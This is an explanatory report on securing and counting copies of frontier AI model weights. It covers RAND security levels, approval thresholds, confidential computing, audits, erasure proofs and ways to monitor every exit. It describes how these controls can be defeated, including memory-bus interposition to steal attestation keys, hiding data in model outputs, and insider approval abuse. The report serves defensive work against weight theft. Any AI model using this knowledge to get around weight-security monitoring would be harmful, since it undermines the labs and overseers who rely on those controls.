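Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the lab records each one. At most 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

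Researchers often say they need direct access to weights, and RAND gives labs three ways to provide something close to it:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers can fine-tune a model through functions that return the results of calculations but not the weights. The review has to be careful, because a function that reads one weight at a time can be run until it has read them all.
- **Limited output.** Up to 100 people can run any code they like on the weights, but very little data can leave the machine, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
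- **An isolated network.** Up to 50 people can work with the weights directly in a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

RAND acknowledges that many current tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying their internals, fit none of these options because they give full access to the weights. A lab would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to the isolated room.

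RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have an output quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to take the 0.5-terabyte version of No. 17, but 50 working together could take it in ten months. RAND also advises setting limits as if the weights were much smaller than they are, and by that standard the example quota is too high for the invented lab.

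### What the lab would count

The table compares the entries for No. 18. All figures are illustrative.

| What the lab counts | Number | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| All copies | Up to 28,062 | Every minute |
| Loaded copies | 7,000 to 11,800 on a typical day | Every minute |
| Machines that may receive the data key | 12,500 | Every few weeks |
| Master keys | 6, held in 12 HSMs | About once a year |
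| People who can make or approve copies | 20 | When someone changes jobs |
| People who can change the list of approved software | 15 | When someone changes jobs |

The lab has one master key for each of its six regional stores and keeps each key in two HSMs in case one fails. Separate keys let it cut off one region without affecting the others. A small team could inspect all 12 HSMs and interview all 35 people within a few weeks, but nobody could inspect 28,062 copies in that time.

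The last row is easy to overlook. Someone who can add a program to the approved list can add one that writes the weights to a disk, and the key-release service will then send that program the key. Permission to change the list is therefore a copying right, whatever the person's job title. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, it adds a delay (for example, at least 24 hours) so that others can see a change and block it.

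### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, a lab stops relying on software for its most important protections. It stores weights only in physically separate set-ups, and hardware limits how much data can leave each one, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size per year. Guards and digital systems prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. When confidential computing is available, the lab uses it, and the protected hardware generates the key and never releases it. The six regional master keys would not meet this requirement, because the lab's HSMs send the data key to thousands of machines.

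At SL5, the lab keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use by customers. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, and several people have to review anything that does. Nobody works with the system alone. For serving customers, RAND recommends new devices, similar to HSMs, that hold the weights instead of only the keys. No such device existed when RAND published its report in 2024, and RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

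### How few people should have access

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks restricted interfaces make the choice easier, because they let more people work with a model without being able to take the weights.

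The number of people who have to act together also matters. The table shows the chance that the group includes enough dishonest people to make an illegitimate copy, using Nevo's assumption that the lab is 98% confident in each person, independently of the others.

| People with access | One can act alone | Two have to agree | Three have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
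| 20 | 33% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 8% |

On these assumptions, 50 people who need three approvals are a smaller risk than 10 who can each act alone. That is a reason to prefer strict approval rules to very small groups, although a lab can have both. The calculation fails if the people aren't independent, for example when one of them is the others' boss.

The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends on the machine. A researcher's results may take up a few megabytes a day, so a limit of a few gigabytes a year is tolerable. But if a machine serving No. 18 produces 5,000 tokens a second, it sends out over 600 gigabytes of text a year, about 12 times the 5% that RAND suggests for SL4. For such a machine, a lab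 has to control what kind of data leaves as well as how much.

### What confidential computing can do in 2026

In mid-2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but the technology for accelerators was not ready for production. It has improved since then. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can protect a model that runs across several accelerators and encrypt the links between them.

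The protection also slows models less than many people expected. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works in this field, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, serving slowed by about 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. Bad settings could slow serving by 30% or 40%, which may explain some of the technology's poor reputation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar slowdowns for serving, under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

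At 3%, the invented lab would need about 390 extra machines to do the work of 12,500. The training figure is less certain for a large lab, because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, and a run on 16,000 accelerators has a lot of it. The protection also deliberately disables detailed performance measurements, which can leak information, so engineers would have to take them on unprotected machines with a less valuable model.

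Newer hardware protects larger units. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack and encrypts all the connections between them, according to VentureBeat. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that it would be available from the second half of 2026. If all 100,000 accelerators available to the invented lab were in such racks, the inventory could list 1,389 racks instead of 12,500 machines.

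Confidential computing protects only the machines that use it. Jain and colleagues say that a single unprotected machine or incompatible accelerator breaks the chain of protection, and that most models still run without it. They cite a slowdown of 10% to 20% as one reason, though Asad and Grunseid give lower figures for a well-configured system.

### Physical attacks on protected machines

According to Jain and colleagues, the weights in an accelerator's main memory are not encrypted, even on protected hardware. The chip controls which programs may read them, but someone who could probe the memory directly might recover them. Encrypting this memory would slow the model too much, because the accelerator reads the weights at every step. Asad and Grunseid describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but they assumed the security and tested only the speed, so Jain and colleagues' more detailed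 account seems more reliable.

Confidential computing mainly defends against hostile software. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, it was not designed to resist someone with physical access, so a lab has to assess the building's security separately.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated this weakness with an attack on recent server processors. They used a device on the connection between processor and memory to extract keys that machines use to sign attestation reports. With these keys, an unprotected machine could pass the lab's check and receive the data key. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix.

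RAND's SL4 requires confidential computing that resists physical attacks, so these processors don't meet it by themselves. The result also supports Habryka's side of the dispute over cloud staff, at least on whether a skilled team with access to the machines could defeat their protections. It doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model this way.

The key-release service could therefore also check serial numbers and refuse any machine that isn't in the inventory, even one with a valid attestation report. A thief would then have to imitate a specific machine in the inventory, and two requests from different places under the same serial number would expose the imitation.

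### What labs have put in place

Anthropic has published the most specific account of controls on copying. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to weights. Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. Its longer report on these measures said that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

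These controls resemble RAND's SL3 measures, but the descriptions omit how many people can give the two authorisations, and the risk depends heavily on that number.

Confidential computing for frontier models seems to be at an earlier stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on it with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives a roughly 70% chance that both labs will launch such services by mid-2027.

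The Canadian company Cohere already offers a confidential computing service. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service runs in protected virtual machines and uses an outside service from Intel for attestation. Its aim, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, is to keep customers' prompts and the model's responses private. Protecting weights is a different goal. A system can hide customers' messages from the lab while leaving the lab's own engineers free to copy the model, so an auditor should ask which goal a lab has in mind when it advertises confidential computing.

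### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a "secure weight module" came eighth. This device would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It develops RAND's idea of a hardware security module (HSM) for weights.

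The module would have no operating system and could perform only the few operations needed to run a model. Its memory would have two parts, one for weights, which the lab could write only once, and one for prompts and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that weights could never reach the part that sends out answers. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its contents.

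Such a device would make weights much easier to count. A copy that can't leave its module can be counted like a sealed container in a nuclear store. Unlike copying a file, stealing that copy would lower the count, so an inspector who found 12,499 modules where the record lists 12,500 would know a copy was missing.

Several problems remain. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing cases that can resist the most capable states, and expect a complete module to take several years. Someone also has to create and hold the module's keys, which the chip maker usually does in today's systems. Outsiders could still imitate the model by collecting its answers. Memory that accepts only one set of weights works for finished models but not during training, so the lab would have to protect its checkpoints another way.

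### When the record is correct but the copy is illegitimate

All these controls assume that the people who run the key system act properly. Suppose the invented lab's chief executive wants a private copy of No. 17 for a use the board would not allow, and requests it "for disaster recovery". The chief information security officer and another manager, who both report to the chief executive, approve the request. The key-release service sends the key to a listed machine running approved software, and staff add the copy to the inventory, so every count matches.

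RAND treats cooperation by an organisation's leaders as a separate method of attack. Its experts gave the most capable states a better than 80% chance of using this method to gain access to a typical target, compared with 20% to 40% for criminal groups and similar attackers. The figures are rough averages of opinion, but they suggest that requiring senior people's approval gives weak protection when attackers target those people.

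The lab can make such a copy harder to approve. At SL4, RAND wants employees to know whom to contact outside the organisation, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved. The lab could also divide control of each master key among five parties and require any three to agree. The five might be two executives, a board committee, an outside security firm and a government custodian. The chief executive would then need the agreement of at least one party outside management, which could ask why the disaster recovery copy had to be in a new place.

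Sharing control with outsiders creates risks. A government custodian might demand a copy in return for its cooperation, and an outside firm might be unavailable when a data centre fails and the lab needs to start another. The lab could let two executives restart existing machines on their own while requiring three parties to approve any new machine, location or change to the approved software. An executive who trained a model outside the key system would need none of these approvals, because nobody would have to request a key for that model.

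## Testing whether the inventory is complete

An executive's secret model has no entry in the inventory, and neither does the storage engineer's stray copy. Staff who check only what the inventory lists will find neither, so the lab needs evidence from elsewhere. How much it needs depends on which of three claims it wants to make:

1. Every entry is real, so each listed copy exists in the place the inventory gives.
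2. Every copy on the lab's known devices has an entry.
3. No copy exists anywhere else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification in much the same way. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared uses of AI chips are accurate, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

The table shows how much evidence each test can provide for each claim.

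| Test | Entries are real | Known devices hold nothing unlisted | No copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing the listed copies | Strong | None | None |
| Comparing the inventory with logs | Some | Good, for the period the logs cover | Some, if the logs show data leaving |
| Two independent searches | None | An estimate, if nobody is hiding copies | None |
| Random inspection | Some | An upper limit | None |
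| Proof of secure erasure | None | Strong, for one device at one moment | None |
| Watching every exit | None | None | Good, for copies made after the watching began |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some | Some | Some |

### Checking that entries are real

The first claim is the easiest to test. Staff go to each listed location, hash the files and compare the results with the inventory. If a partner holds the copy, the lab can send a new random number and ask for a hash of that number combined with a randomly chosen part of the file. The partner can't compute the answer without the file.

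The partner might fetch that part of the file from a different machine, though. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests timing the reply to detect this. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that timing could tell one AI server's memory from another's.

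This test can reveal a missing drive, but a perfect result is almost no evidence for the other two claims.

### Comparing the inventory with other records

Reconciliation means comparing the inventory with records that other systems keep for their own purposes. Four are useful to the invented lab.

| Record | What staff compare | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Storage log | Full reads and writes of a model, with new entries and known uses | Someone made a copy |
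| Key log | Releases of the data key, with listed machines and recorded starts | Someone started a private copy |
| Network log | Data leaving each site, with approved transfers | Someone moved a copy |
| Compute log | Accelerator-hours used, with declared jobs | Someone trained or ran an undeclared model |

The storage engineer's theft would appear in the storage log as a 2-terabyte read of No. 17 and a 2-terabyte write to an old account, but the inventory would have no entry for the new copy. A person scrolling through the log would probably miss this, but if servers loaded the model 40 times that month, a program could match 40 of the 41 reads to server start-ups and flag the one left over.

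The compute log supports a different kind of argument, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting". A data centre declares what its chips did, and an inspector checks some of the declarations, for example by re-running part of the work. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation.

The invented lab's 100,000 accelerators provide 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose it can account for 97% of them, leaving 2.16 million unexplained. Pre-training the base model took 16,000 accelerators for 100 days, or 38.4 million hours, so an executive who used only the unexplained hours would need about 18 months to repeat it. But a private copy of No. 18 running on eight accelerators uses only 5,760 hours a month, less than 0.3% of the unexplained hours. Compute accounting is therefore a good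 way to detect secret training, but it works poorly for secret use. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

Reconciliation works only if the insider can't alter both records being compared. If different teams run the four logs, the storage engineer would have to change at least two of them consistently, but a chief executive could give orders to all four teams. The logs also have to go back far enough. A lab that began recording full reads in January has no read record to check for a copy made the previous December. Someone also has to compare the records on a schedule, since Google's logs held evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months before anyone looked.

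Some mismatches will be innocent. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. A lab that always accepts "malfunction" as an explanation gives cheats an excuse, but if it treats every fault as theft, staff will soon ignore the results. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance on the steps of an investigation.

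### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists count animals they can't see by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Public health researchers do the same with overlapping lists of people. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two lists:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

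Suppose one team at the invented lab scans storage for files that resemble its models and finds 400 copies. A second team works from network records and finds 300, of which 240 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 240 of the first team's 400 copies, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all copies, the estimated total is 300 / 0.6 = 500. Together the teams found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different copies, so there are about 40 that neither team has found.

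The French study lists four conditions for using the formula: the sources are independent, the researchers match records correctly, everyone has the same chance of appearing in a source, and nobody enters or leaves the population during the study. A lab can meet the second and fourth fairly easily for stored copies, because hashes and file locations make matching simple and a search can finish before much changes.

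Independence is harder to achieve, because teams that start from the same list of storage accounts will tend to find the same copies and miss the same ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* identifies this as a possible problem in hospital data, where the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it to the other source. It recommends using at least three sources, since two aren't enough to measure how much they depend on each other.

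The method can't account for copies that someone has deliberately hidden. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* states the assumption that every member of the population has the same nonzero chance of being found, and adds that people, unlike animals, can refuse capture. A copy on a drive in the engineer's home has no chance of being found by either team. If there were 100 such copies, the teams would still find 400 and 300 with 240 in common, and would still estimate 500 when the true number was 600. A third search wouldn't correct the estimate if it couldn't reach the engineer's home either.

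This limit is general. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such estimate depends on an assumption about how the items nobody found relate to the ones somebody did, and that this assumption can't be tested from the data. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals. The three researchers advise against publishing an estimate unless the assumption is well justified.

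A lab can probably justify the assumption for forgotten copies, such as old test folders, and could reasonably report that about 40 of them remain. It has no basis for estimating how many copies someone is hiding.

The lab can at least measure how good its searchers are. A separate team could hide 50 decoys in various parts of the lab's storage, using files that resemble a model but are useless. If the searchers find 45, they can expect to find about 90% of copies hidden in similar ways, but a careful insider may hide copies better than the decoy team did.

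### Inspecting devices at random

Random inspection doesn't require any assumption about why a copy is where it is, but inspectors must choose the devices themselves, examine each one thoroughly, and give nobody time to move a copy first.

Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 of the lab's 100,000 storage devices and find no unlisted copies. Each hidden copy had a 97% chance of being outside the sample. If D devices have one, the chance that the inspectors missed them all is about

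0.97^D

If 100 devices had an unlisted copy, the chance of a clean result would be just under 5%. After a clean result, the lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 100 devices have one. Larger samples lower this limit slowly.

| Devices inspected, all clean | Devices that could still have a copy, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 100 |
| 10,000 | 28 |
| 30,000 | 8 |
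| 50,000 | 4 |
| 95,000 | 0 |

One copy is enough for a leak, so inspectors would have to examine nearly every device. The figures also hold only if inspectors recognise every copy they come across. If they recognise only 80%, perhaps because some files are encrypted, the limit after 3,000 inspections rises from about 100 to about 125.

Sampling is much better at detecting a hidden copy that someone uses repeatedly on machines that inspectors monitor than one kept on an unplugged drive, which leaves no records to check. A private copy that answers thousands of questions a day leaves thousands of records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a data centre that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records it has.

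### Proving that a device is empty

An inspector can check that a device has no room for a copy without searching the device. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea for small devices such as wireless sensors. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device stores the data and sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no space left for anything else.

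Sending everything back is slow. In a faster version, the device returns a short code computed from all the data with a key. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device can't compute the code as it goes along and throw the data away.

A successful proof shows that nothing else was in the device's writable memory when it finished. It doesn't show what was there an hour earlier, and Perito and Tsudik didn't intend it to. If the device had a stolen model, the procedure destroys the evidence, so an investigator should search first and erase afterwards. The proof also assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, so a hidden second disk would defeat it. Finally, it assumes that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device gets no outside help during the test.

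A sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took 59 seconds to receive the random data and another 28 to compute the code. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) later tested seven methods on three small devices and found none best in every setting. One of the methods it reviews can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Most earlier methods assumed that the device was isolated. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) replaces that assumption with a time limit. The inspector asks for randomly chosen blocks and accepts only answers that arrive too quickly to have come from an accomplice. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed requests are enough to prove the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance that a cheating device passes.

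An AI server has many millions of times as much memory. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports tests by the company Amodo Design, which adapted the 2024 method. To avoid sending so much data over the network, the server generates the data that fills its memory from a short seed. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a server that discarded some values couldn't recompute them within the time limit, which the tests assumed to be a thousandth of a second.

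Generating the values takes far more work than storing them. Treating 130 gigabytes of memory as one block would have meant calculating about 2,000 values for every one kept, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller blocks reduced the estimate for all the volatile memory in one tray of a recent NVIDIA system, the GB200, to 43 minutes. Disks take longer to wipe. A test drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, so wiping a system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours. These times are projections from smaller tests.

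The server has to wipe all its memory and disks at the same time, because otherwise its operator could save a model by moving it from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. Connected servers also have to be wiped together, so the invented lab would have to stop all 12,500 of its serving machines for a day, or physically disconnect one group at a time.

The software that runs the test also needs a little memory that stays unwiped. samdorey expects to get this below about 1 gigabyte. If 1 gigabyte stayed unwiped on each of the 12,500 machines, the total would be over 12 terabytes, enough for six copies of No. 17 split across the machines. Six is an upper limit because working software would fill much of that space, but the 0.5-terabyte version would need only about 4% of the total. Cankaya also lists the spare capacity in flash drives, which erasure may miss, as an open problem.

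The method is too disruptive for a weekly check, so it is most useful at particular times, such as when the lab returns rented machines, after it has promised to delete a model, or before a new training run.

### The argument that completeness can't be shown

None of these tests would find a drive in a kitchen drawer. From that, one can argue that no lab will ever be able to show that its inventory is complete:

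- Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft creates no shortage.
- Nobody can inspect a device without knowing that it exists.
- The logs that might have recorded the copying may have started too late, or the thief may have altered them.
- Part of the recipe is in people's heads, so destroying every copy wouldn't stop them from rebuilding the model.

Any evidence the lab produces would look the same if there were one more undiscovered copy. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues describe the same difficulty for missing people, but here whoever holds the missing copy may also want to keep it hidden.

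For models that already exist, the argument seems right. Engineers have been able to read No. 17 for months, and partners run versions of it in buildings the lab doesn't control, so a search that starts now can't rule out a copy made last year.

The four points are not equally strong. The last is about rebuilding a model, which takes a great deal of compute, and governments may be able to limit access to compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because many small data centres can train a model together. The point about logs applies to models whose records are already incomplete, and a lab can start keeping records earlier for its next model. The first two points matter only if a copy can get out unnoticed.

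### Watching every way out

The best reply is a narrower claim that doesn't require searching the world for copies. If the weights have only ever existed inside one building with few exits, and someone has recorded and watched every exit since before training began, then any copy outside must have passed through one of those exits, where the lab can measure how much data leaves.

RAND's highest security level limits outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a month. The invented lab needs 130 days to train a model like No. 17. At that limit, at most about 217 gigabytes could leave during training, which is less than half of even the 0.5-terabyte version. After ten months, 500 gigabytes could have left, enough for that whole version. A volume limit therefore only delays theft, so the lab also has to check what data is leaving.

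Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for this purpose, which would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to an auditor. The operator keeps the data and has to produce any part the auditor later asks for. The device also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites unused fields, since an operator could hide information in either. Simple glass splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but they have not yet tested the design on real hardware.

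The model's own answers are the hardest traffic to check, because a dishonest operator can hide data in the choice between almost equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token would get past existing checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a 1-terabyte model out in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity.

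An auditor could close most of that gap by re-running a sample of requests and requiring identical answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting models' exact outputs on four types of NVIDIA chip. Most of the information required for this, such as the software version, stays fixed while a model runs, but the operator also has to record how many requests the server processed together each time.

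Watching the cables does nothing about an engineer with a drive in a pocket. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others, and compare the problem to an insider threat, because the aim is to stop an operator from communicating secretly with its own machines. Cankaya's working draft describes what the monitoring would involve:

- Guards or cameras would record who enters, who leaves and which devices they touch.
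- Sensors would listen for suspicious radio and sound signals.
- Inspectors would watch the outer perimeter and the cabling of the network taps, and examine other equipment at random.

The machines would also have to start out empty, and a proof of secure erasure could help to show that they did.

The invented lab could plausibly do this for the 2,000 machines that train its next model, because they are in one place and need few outside connections. It would be much harder for a version like No. 18 once it runs on 12,500 machines, many of them belonging to cloud companies and customers. Each new site adds ways for a copy to leave, and a single unmonitored site would mean the lab couldn't claim its inventory is complete. The approach therefore works better for models that a lab hasn't released, or uses only internally, than for its main products.

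Opinions differ on how close this is to being practical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require major investment in new infrastructure. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the hardware, and expect that cheats could get around most of it without substantial further research. Both can be right, because equipment can rest on well-understood science and still be unbuilt and untested. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, calls the existing technologies a patchwork. It proposes extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could view.

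Anthropic's published controls include some of what is needed, such as limits on outgoing data, but they don't amount to a claim that Anthropic has monitored every route by which data could leave from the start. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders, no lab can credibly claim that its boundary would hold against its own senior staff.

### Internal audit

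A monitored boundary is only as trustworthy as the people who monitor it. Senior management usually appoints those people, and the EU Code counts senior management as a possible insider threat.

Large companies already have a partial answer in internal audit, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Testing an inventory would belong mainly to systems audits, which cover access controls, logging and the protection of weights. It needs less specialised knowledge of AI than testing a model does, because security auditors already know how to check logs and permissions.

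Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access to information, which is a big advantage when checking whether anything is missing. They could read the storage logs directly and interview the engineers. But each auditor with access to sensitive systems is also another insider. Gomez and colleagues list options for managing this risk, including graded levels of access, time limits on access, and "clean rooms" where auditors can examine material under controlled conditions.

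The auditor's independence is the weak point. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett, who warned that independence would be difficult to preserve in fast-moving labs led by their founders. An auditor who reports to the board is independent of the chief executive only if the board is. At the invented lab, the board could help by keeping the power to hire, pay and dismiss the chief auditor, and by letting the auditor choose when to check, since an annual audit with a published date would give an executive weeks to move a copy.

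### Outside auditors and regulators

An outside audit firm depends less on the chief executive's goodwill, though the lab still pays the firm. Gomez and colleagues consider full outsourcing better for independence but worse for security, because more of the lab's sensitive information reaches outsiders. A mixed arrangement, with an internal chief auditor and outside specialists, would let the lab decide what each group may see.

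Outside checks on AI labs have so far focused on questions other than whether an inventory is complete. Gomez and colleagues reported in December 2025 that labs were commissioning outsiders to test particular models for dangerous abilities and obtaining standard security certificates, but found little evidence that this work extended to company-wide controls. Even a good test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks doesn't show how many copies of the model exist.

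A lab can't dismiss its regulator. But a regulator that can't search the lab's storage, as seems to be true of the EU's AI Office, has to rely on the people who wrote the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras if governments allowed it.

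### Records that the lab can't rewrite

Giving someone else a copy of the evidence also protects against an executive, and it is easy to do. The invented lab could send an outside custodian a hash of its storage, key and network logs every midnight. A hash is only 32 bytes and doesn't reveal what is in the logs.

Suppose an engineer copies No. 17 on 3 March on the chief executive's orders, and in June the chief executive tells staff to delete the line recording the copy from the log. The altered log will no longer match the hash that the custodian received on 3 March. To avoid the mismatch, the chief executive would have had to falsify the log before midnight on 3 March, with the help of whoever ran the log.

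The custodian can't tell whether the original log was accurate, because a false log also produces a valid hash. Cankaya and colleagues' design therefore has separate equipment capture the traffic, with both sides receiving the hashes at nearly the same time.

Cankaya applies the same idea to models. One of the draft's example treaty rules would require developers to lodge hashes of all their checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, with at least one independent body. If investigators later found a model on a lab's machines whose hash wasn't on that body's list, they would know that something had gone unreported, and the lab couldn't claim to have lost the entry. The investigators would still need to test the model's parentage, in case it was only a listed model with trivial changes.

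### Asking the people involved

The remaining evidence comes from staff, who can report on all three claims, including copies on devices that no inspector knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective and notes that they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. They think whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie.

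A rough calculation suggests that staff reports are more likely to reveal a secret training run than a secret copy, because more people would know about the run. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 60 people know about a secret training run, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If three people know about a secret copy, the chance is about 14%. As with approvals, the independence assumption fails if everyone involved has the same boss.

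Better protection for whistleblowers would raise the 5%. Auditors could also interview staff separately about details that accomplices might not have rehearsed, such as which machines were down for maintenance on a particular weekend. Neither measure would do much about the storage engineer, who has no accomplice to report the theft.
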